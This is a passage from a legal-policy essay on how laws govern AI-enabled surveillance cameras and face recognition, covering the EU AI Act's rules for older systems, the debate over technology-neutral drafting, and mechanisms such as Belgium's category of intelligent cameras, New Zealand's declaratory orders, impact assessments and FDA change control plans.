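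A police force that matches faces in recordings instead of live pictures can therefore do so for many more purposes, even with the same cameras and software. Waiting a few minutes is not enough, because the definition of live use includes short delays intended to evade the rule. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, a delay becomes significant at the latest when the person has probably left the place. On that approach, police could scan a railway station's morning footage in the afternoon under the more permissive rules for recordings.

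The prohibition covers only the use of live identification for law enforcement. A shop that scans customers to spot known thieves for its own purposes falls under the high-risk rules and the GDPR instead.

### One camera system from 2024 to 2028

Suppose a city in the EU bought a system of street cameras in 2024. Its software was trained on labelled pictures and counts people and vehicles. The supplier adds behaviour detection in October 2026 and face search in March 2028. The city runs the control room and the police use the footage. National law would also have to allow each function, and it did not allow the school program in Nice.

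The counting software of 2024 is an AI system, but counting people on a street is on neither list, so the city has none of the duties for high-risk systems. Since February 2025 it has had a general duty concerning its staff's knowledge of AI, which the Omnibus reduced to taking measures to support that knowledge.

The effect of the 2026 update depends on what the software detects. Detecting a person on the ground or a dense crowd is not in itself a listed use. Detecting "aggressive behaviour" is a less certain case, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions *or intentions* from biometric data. The preamble excludes from this definition software that merely detects obvious gestures and movements. The supplier could argue that its program detects raised fists, and an objector could reply that labelling a raised fist aggressive attributes an intention to the person. If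 the objector is right, the function is high-risk, and in a workplace or school it would generally be prohibited.

High-risk status would make little difference in October 2026. The supplier could switch on the function without a conformity assessment, and the system would be exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changed significantly or August 2030 arrived. Since August 2026, deployers of emotion recognition have had to tell people about it, except where the law permits its use to detect or investigate crime. But for older high-risk systems, Article 111(2) suspends "this Regulation", apart from the prohibitions. The city could therefore argue that it need not inform anyone, although lawmakers probably did not intend that.

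If police used the alerts to judge how likely a particular person was to offend, a different entry in Annex III would apply. Making that prediction solely from profiling has been illegal since February 2025, with no exemption for older systems.

The March 2028 face search is a listed use and is introduced after the high-risk rules take effect. If the supplier builds it into the existing system, this is almost certainly a significant change of design. The supplier must complete a conformity assessment, with an outside assessor unless it has followed the EU's official technical standards. The city and the police must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Police must obtain authorization for targeted searches and may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based only on a match. The behaviour detection may also lose its exemption because it is now part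 of a changed system.

The supplier might instead sell face search as a separate program. If it had sold an identical version elsewhere in the EU before 2 December 2027, the city's new copy would apparently also be grandfathered. The exemption covers the Act's "operators", which include deployers, so on a literal reading the police would not need authorization under the Act for searches until August 2030. The Commission could argue that the program forms a single system with the city's cameras and control room, as its draft guidelines suggest for linked components. European data protection law for policing would still require the searches to be strictly necessary.

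The city could also become the provider if its own technicians connected a general image-matching tool to the stored footage and used it to identify people. The city would then have given the tool a high-risk purpose and would have to arrange the conformity assessment itself.

Police could not rely on the exemption for older systems to run the same search on live pictures. They would need a national law that allows the search, one of the three permitted purposes and an authorization, however old the cameras and software were.

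## The argument over technology-neutral drafting, and rules that force a new decision

Lawmakers have not had to change the AI Act's broad definition of AI, but they have already had to extend its list of prohibited uses. Legal scholars have debated broad and specific drafting for some twenty years, usually in relation to telephones, copyright or databases. Politicians and officials tend to treat technology-neutral wording as the obvious choice, but scholars are more doubtful, including some who favour it.

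### Why drafters prefer neutral wording

The usual argument for technology-neutral laws is that they still apply as technology changes. Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, cites a 1988 US law on video rental privacy, which covers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual material". In 2012 a federal judge applied it to the streaming service Hulu, which a law limited to cassettes would not have covered. The judge reasoned that Congress had meant to protect information about what people watch, regardless of how the video is delivered.

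Neutral wording can also prevent arbitrary distinctions. Until 2007, the rules for spying on communications under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 depended partly on how a call travelled. The National Security Agency faced significant hurdles to listening to a foreigner abroad if the call went by cable, and almost none if it went by satellite. Officials argued that a terrorist's protection should not depend on a phone company's choice of route. Congress removed the distinction in 2007, and did so again in 2008 after the 2007 law expired.

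A neutral law is also harder to evade, because changing the technique does not change the function. Even a definition that lists technologies can work this way. The main US law against computer hacking defines a computer as an "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device". The list is meant to be exhaustive, and a federal appeals court read it as covering every mobile phone and iPod.

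Judges can pursue neutrality too. In *The Internet, The Fourth Amendment, and Technology Neutrality*, Kerr defends it as a way to give people roughly the same constitutional protection online as offline.

*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that people who call for neutrality use the word in several senses. Some want a law to survive new inventions, some want equal rules online and offline, and some want to encourage people to adopt a technology. A rule that treats email exactly like letters achieves equality but may not last long once people stop sending either.

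*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) describes technology-neutral drafting as a trade-off between durability and legal certainty. A law should be abstract enough to last, but concrete enough for people to know what it requires today. The balance depends on the law's purpose, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and evaluating them periodically. Gikay's proposal for British police would similarly put general safeguards in an Act and details in secondary legislation.

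### The machine the drafters had in mind

Neutral words can still contain assumptions about technology. Birnhack looked for them in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, the predecessor of the GDPR. The directive was more neutral than Birnhack expected, since its drafters relied on ideas from the 1970s and early 1980s. But it assumed that data moves in a line, with an organization collecting it, storing it in something like a large database, using it and passing it on.

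In that sequence, people can exercise their rights only at the few points where they meet the organization. Software applied to old footage fits the sequence badly because it produces new personal data, such as a facial template, long after the person walked past the camera. By then, there is no further meeting at which to tell them or ask for consent.

Birnhack concludes that purely neutral legislation is largely a myth. He replaces the choice between neutral and specific laws with several scales, including one from abstract to concrete. The legal scholar Marco Almada also questioned both camps' assumptions in a 2024 paper, *Two Dogmas of Technology-Neutral Regulation*.

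Open wording also moves power to judges, who decide case by case and after the event what the legislature left open. Birnhack prefers specific rules when a restrictive law might discourage innovation or speech, because people can see where the restriction ends. Uncertainty is a problem for businesses in California, which still do not know whether the state's wiretap law treats an AI supplier as an eavesdropper.

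The assumptions in a technology-neutral text do the most harm when a new technology works very differently from earlier ones. *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, a study of British identity policy, gives the example of "zero-knowledge" systems, which let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, such as that they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. Drafters who assume that proving identity means handing over records may write general rules that make little sense for such a system.

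In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg also rejects the assumption that general wording ensures that a law lasts and treats old and new technologies equally. Greenberg finds four problems inherent in technology-neutral drafting and considers it a second-best approach. The main example is US copyright law, which Congress wrote to cover methods "now known or later developed". A published reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, agrees with much of the analysis but blames some of the errors on judges who did not apply neutrality faithfully. If the reply is right, better judging would solve part of the problem, but legislatures still have to consider how judges are likely to interpret their wording.

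### Ohm's case for laws that go out of date

Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, made the fullest argument for specific surveillance laws in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). When such a law goes out of date, officials who want to use the new technology must return to the legislature. Ohm sees this as an advantage, though most people regard an outdated law as a failure.

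Ohm accepts that similar technologies deserve similar rules, but thinks a principle of neutrality adds nothing to that idea. At the US border, agents may search luggage without suspicion. One scholar had invoked technological neutrality to argue that laptops should be treated like pads of paper. Civil liberties groups replied that a laptop holds so much of a person's life that it is more like a home. Ohm answers that the dispute is about whether laptops are like paper, so presuming that they are gives one side's argument double weight. The same objection applies when a council calls face search just another way of watching its cameras.

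A neutral law can also come to cover more than lawmakers studied. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires telecoms carriers to build networks that police can tap. The hearings and committee reports focused on digital telephone exchanges. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services connected to the ordinary telephone network. Libraries and universities objected, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Ohm argues that even people who agree with that reading should concede that Congress had said little about either service.

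Officials say that legislators do not understand technology well enough to write detailed rules. Ohm replies that a technology-neutral surveillance law usually leaves the decision to the government agencies that conduct the surveillance, and seldom to neutral experts. These agencies see one side of the argument and often work in secret.

In the debate over satellites and cables, officials told Congress that almost all transoceanic calls had gone by satellite in 1978, and that lawmakers therefore could not have meant to restrict the agency's access to them. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, called such claims exaggerated, because satellites and cables had both carried large numbers of calls. Ohm did not settle which account was correct, but suspected that Congress had not looked into the question enough because technology neutrality seemed so obviously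 right.

### How specific a law should be

Even Ohm thinks a law can be too specific. In 2000 the press discovered Carnivore, an FBI tool for capturing internet traffic. In 2001 Congress required agents to report to a court when they used their own pen register device on a "packet-switched data network", a level of specificity Ohm thought about right. A year later it required further reports on "the DCS 1000 program", Carnivore's new name, "or any subsequent version". The FBI could have avoided that duty by using a different program. Ohm advises describing a technology one or two levels more generally than its product name.

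| Too specific | About right | Too general |
|---|---|---|
| DCS-1000 | Packet-capture device | Surveillance software |
| Magic Lantern | Keystroke logging software | Spyware |
| Agema Thermovision 210 | Heat-sensing cameras | Cameras |
| L-3 Provision | Whole-body scanners | Radiation scanners |

On this scale, "face-matching software" would be a sensible term and "BriefCam" would be too narrow. Each of the examples names something that an agency would knowingly acquire for a distinct job, but the problem has changed since 2010. A single video-analytics package may now match faces, search clothing and follow a person's gait, so a law written at the recommended level would cover some of its functions and omit others.

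### What happens when the old words no longer fit

Ohm compares a technology-specific law to one whose expiry date depends on technological change. The original pen register law applied to "numbers dialed". It still worked when people moved from landlines to cordless and mobile phones, which raised mostly familiar questions. It no longer fit when they moved to the internet, and Congress had to decide whether agents could collect the equivalent information about emails and web traffic. A fixed four-year expiry would have forced a pointless debate in 1990. A ten-year expiry would have forced debates in 1996, probably too early, and 2006, probably too late. Congress amended the law in 2001, which Ohm considers close to the ideal time.

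The timing looks worse for phone trackers. The old wording barely covered them by the mid-1990s, but agents did not have to ask Congress for anything and had more freedom until 2001.

Ohm expected two background rules to prevent this. He thought the Fourth Amendment was so unclear about new techniques that careful government lawyers would hesitate, and that phone and internet companies would resist unusual requests for fear of lawsuits from their customers. But phone trackers collect signals directly from the phones, so no company can refuse. Police who run new software on their own cameras do not need a company's consent either. That leaves the caution of government lawyers, which did not keep phone trackers out of use.

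What officials may do when a statute is silent also varies between countries. In France, a town whose camera statute does not mention analysis must wait for Parliament to authorize it. In England, police can fall back on the common law, so a specific statute that went out of date could leave them with more discretion than before. Ohm's argument holds only where officials lack power until the legislature grants it, or at least where judges are reluctant to treat a statute's silence as permission.

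Another reply is that legislatures rarely update definitions. Illinois did not change its list of biometric identifiers when it amended the law in 2024, and Congress has not updated the definition of an autodialer since 1991. Ohm accepts that correcting a bad general rule takes political will, but he argues that this counts against neutral laws, because lawmakers stop paying attention once they have passed one.

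Legislatures do revisit a law when a powerful agency needs them to. The Justice Department had asked for changes to the pen register law for several years before it got them in the weeks after 11 September, and intelligence officials pressed for about two years before they got their amendments on foreign calls. People who are no longer covered by a law meant to protect them seldom have comparable access to legislators. Ohm's argument is therefore much stronger for laws that grant a power than for laws that protect people.

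### Laws with an expiry date

An ordinary expiry clause ends a law on a fixed day unless lawmakers renew it, so nobody has to notice that the technology has changed. Jacob Gersen, whose work Ohm discusses, argues that temporary laws help legislators who are short of information or uncertain about the future. Supporters of a bill can also win over doubters by promising them a second vote. The drawback is that lawmakers must find a majority again, even if nothing has changed.

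The 2007 amendment on foreign calls had a six-month limit, which forced a debate that led to the 2008 law. That law also had an expiry date, and Congress renewed its surveillance power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal also widened the range of companies that the government could order to help. A renewal vote lets critics object, but it also lets an agency ask for more, as happened in France when the Olympics experiment came up for extension.

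An expiry date can force legislators to vote on a law again without ensuring that they know how it is being used. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which had an expiry date from the start, let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, under orders from a secret court. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, although the public and many legislators did not know about the collection.

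The clause became useful after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in 2013. A federal appeals court in New York held in May 2015 that the section did not authorize the programme. Because the section was due to expire on 1 June, the government could not wait for the criticism to pass. The section lapsed that day, and the next day Congress passed a law that restored the power without the bulk collection. In March 2020 the section lapsed again when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

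Other rules require a new decision when the technology or its use changes, rather than on a set date. Someone then has to notice the change and report it.

| Device | Who must notice | Who decides | If nobody reports the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New Zealand's declaratory orders** | The officer who wants to use a technique | A judge, whose view is advisory | The officer may go ahead, and a defendant may later challenge the evidence. |
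| **Belgium's category of intelligent cameras** | The camera's operator | Parliament, in advance | The use continues until a regulator or a complainant discovers it. |
| **European impact assessments** | The organization using the data | The organization, or the regulator if a high risk remains | The regulator can order changes or impose a fine if it finds out. |
| **US federal privacy assessments** | The agency running the system | A senior official in the same agency | Auditors may criticize the agency, but outsiders struggle to sue. |
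| **US plans for medical devices** | The manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration, in advance | The changed device may be on the market illegally. |

### New Zealand lets officers ask a judge

New Zealand's Search and Surveillance Act 2012 regulates three kinds of surveillance device, defined by whether they intercept private communications, track people or things, or watch private activity. A new technique may do none of these. An officer who wants to use a device, technique or procedure that no statute specifically authorizes, and that might intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, can ask a judge for a declaratory order. The judge considers whether the proposed use would be reasonable and lawful in the circumstances.

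The order does not give the police a new power. An earlier version of the bill included a "residual warrant", which would have let judges authorize techniques that Parliament had not considered. Lawmakers replaced it with the advisory order so that a judge could not fill every gap Parliament left. The weakness is that an officer has little to gain from asking, because a favourable answer does not bind the court that later tries the case, and an unfavourable one makes it hard to go ahead.

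Police must include the number of applications in their annual reports. Officers appear to have used the procedure very rarely. In early 2020, New Zealand police tested Clearview AI's face search without clearing it with their commissioner or consulting the privacy commissioner. The officers could have asked whether the technique needed a judge's opinion, but the Act left it to them to ask. After the test became public, the police adopted a policy for approving new technology and set up an outside panel to advise on it.

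Declaratory orders would probably work better if officers had to apply for them. Parliament would then need to define "new technique", and police could argue that software which speeds up an existing search is not one. A duty to apply might also bring judges many trivial applications. San Diego's council had a similar problem when its broad definition included internet search engines.

### Belgium gives intelligent cameras their own category

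Belgium's 2007 camera law, as amended in 2018, separates ordinary cameras from intelligent ones. An intelligent camera has components or software that can process the images it collects, whether or not it is linked to a database. An ordinary camera therefore becomes an intelligent one when its owner adds analysis software, even if the hardware stays the same.

The law then allows operators to link an intelligent camera to a register or file of personal data only to recognize number plates. A shop may use software that detects movement or counts visitors, subject to data protection law, but may not compare customers' faces with a list of thieves unless Parliament amends the law. The category of intelligent cameras is open, but the law permits only one kind of link to personal data, which avoids much of the argument that French towns had over what their statute did not address.

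Operators must declare their cameras to the police and keep a register of their use. The operator has to recognize when an update has moved a camera into the other category, which may not be obvious if the supplier installed the update remotely. An inspector looking at the outside of the camera would see no difference.

Belgian police work under a separate statute, which also recognizes intelligent cameras but lets officers use them more widely. Federal police tested facial recognition at Brussels Airport from 2017. The body that supervises police data learned of the system in 2019 from a press interview with the head of the federal police. It found that the law did not give a sufficient basis for processing the biometric data and ordered the police to stop. The statute named intelligent cameras but did not settle which databases the police could create with them, and that question reached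 the supervisor only through the press.

### Impact assessments that should be done again

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organization to assess the impact of data processing likely to create a high risk for people. The organization must review the processing when necessary, "at least when there is a change of the risk". This trigger is technology-neutral, and adding face matching to existing cameras would almost certainly meet it. It also covers changes that involve no new software, such as using traffic cameras to monitor demonstrations.

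The organization judges for itself whether the risk has changed. It must seek advice from its data protection officer if it has one, but it has to consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards. It does not have to publish the assessment, so a council that decides nothing important has changed may leave no public record of that decision. A regulator can fine an organization up to €10 million, or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, although some countries limit fines for public bodies.

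Police forces have a weaker version of the duty. The EU's directive on policing requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing begins, but unlike the GDPR, its article on assessments has no clause on reviewing them. A more general article still requires police to keep their safeguards up to date. The difference matters for old databases, where software can change the risk even if police collect no new data.

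The French regulator had to demand impact assessments from both Nice and the interior ministry. A missed review of an existing assessment is harder to find than a missing assessment, because the organization can show an inspector a document that was accurate when written.

American federal agencies have a more detailed trigger. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. In 2003 the White House Office of Management and Budget listed nine changes that call for a new or updated assessment. They include converting paper records to electronic ones, merging databases, adding commercial data and making anonymous information identifiable. Another is using an existing system in a new way, including by applying new technology, that significantly changes how the agency manages personal information.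 Adding face search to a photograph database would qualify.

The FBI assessed its photograph system in 2008, began a face-search pilot in 2011 and published a new assessment only in September 2015. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the bureau had not updated the assessment in time. An FBI unit that ran face searches for agents also started work in 2011, about four years before its first published assessment. A precise list did not lead to a prompt decision, because the FBI and its parent department controlled the timing.

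Outsiders have little chance of enforcing the duty. The privacy group EPIC sued in 2018 because the Commerce Department had not completed its assessments before deciding to add a citizenship question to the census. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2019 that EPIC could not sue because neither the group nor its members had suffered the required kind of harm. San Diego residents have a stronger position, at least on paper, because their ordinance lets a person harmed by a material violation claim damages.

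### Change plans for medical devices

Makers of medical software face a similar problem with updates. In the United States, a manufacturer ordinarily needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or would be a major change to its intended use. The manufacturer first decides for itself whether a new clearance is needed, and records its reasons if it decides not to apply. For AI that improves with new data, repeated applications could delay useful corrections.

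Congress addressed this in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. For example, it could retrain scan-reading software using images from additional machines, provided that the new version passes the agreed tests.

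The FDA had already accepted such a plan in 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The manufacturer needs a new application if it skips the agreed tests or makes a significant change that the plan does not cover, and selling the changed device without one is illegal. The agency can inspect the company's records and receives reports of injuries and malfunctions, but no regulator examines every software release as it happens.

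The EU's AI Act uses the same idea when it exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. A city council could also apply it to cameras. If the council approved software that counts vehicles, it could allow the supplier to improve accuracy at night or add a new type of van, with a test after each update. Any attempt to identify a person, follow one across several cameras or search stored footage would need another vote. Councillors would not have to review every security fix.

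The comparison has limits. Medical regulators can check whether a new version finds more tumours, but a better face-matching program may produce fewer false alerts and still intrude more, because police would have reason to use it on more streets. A council's plan would need to limit where, how often and for what purpose police use the software, as well as test its accuracy. Somebody outside the police department and the supplier would also need to check the update log against the plan.
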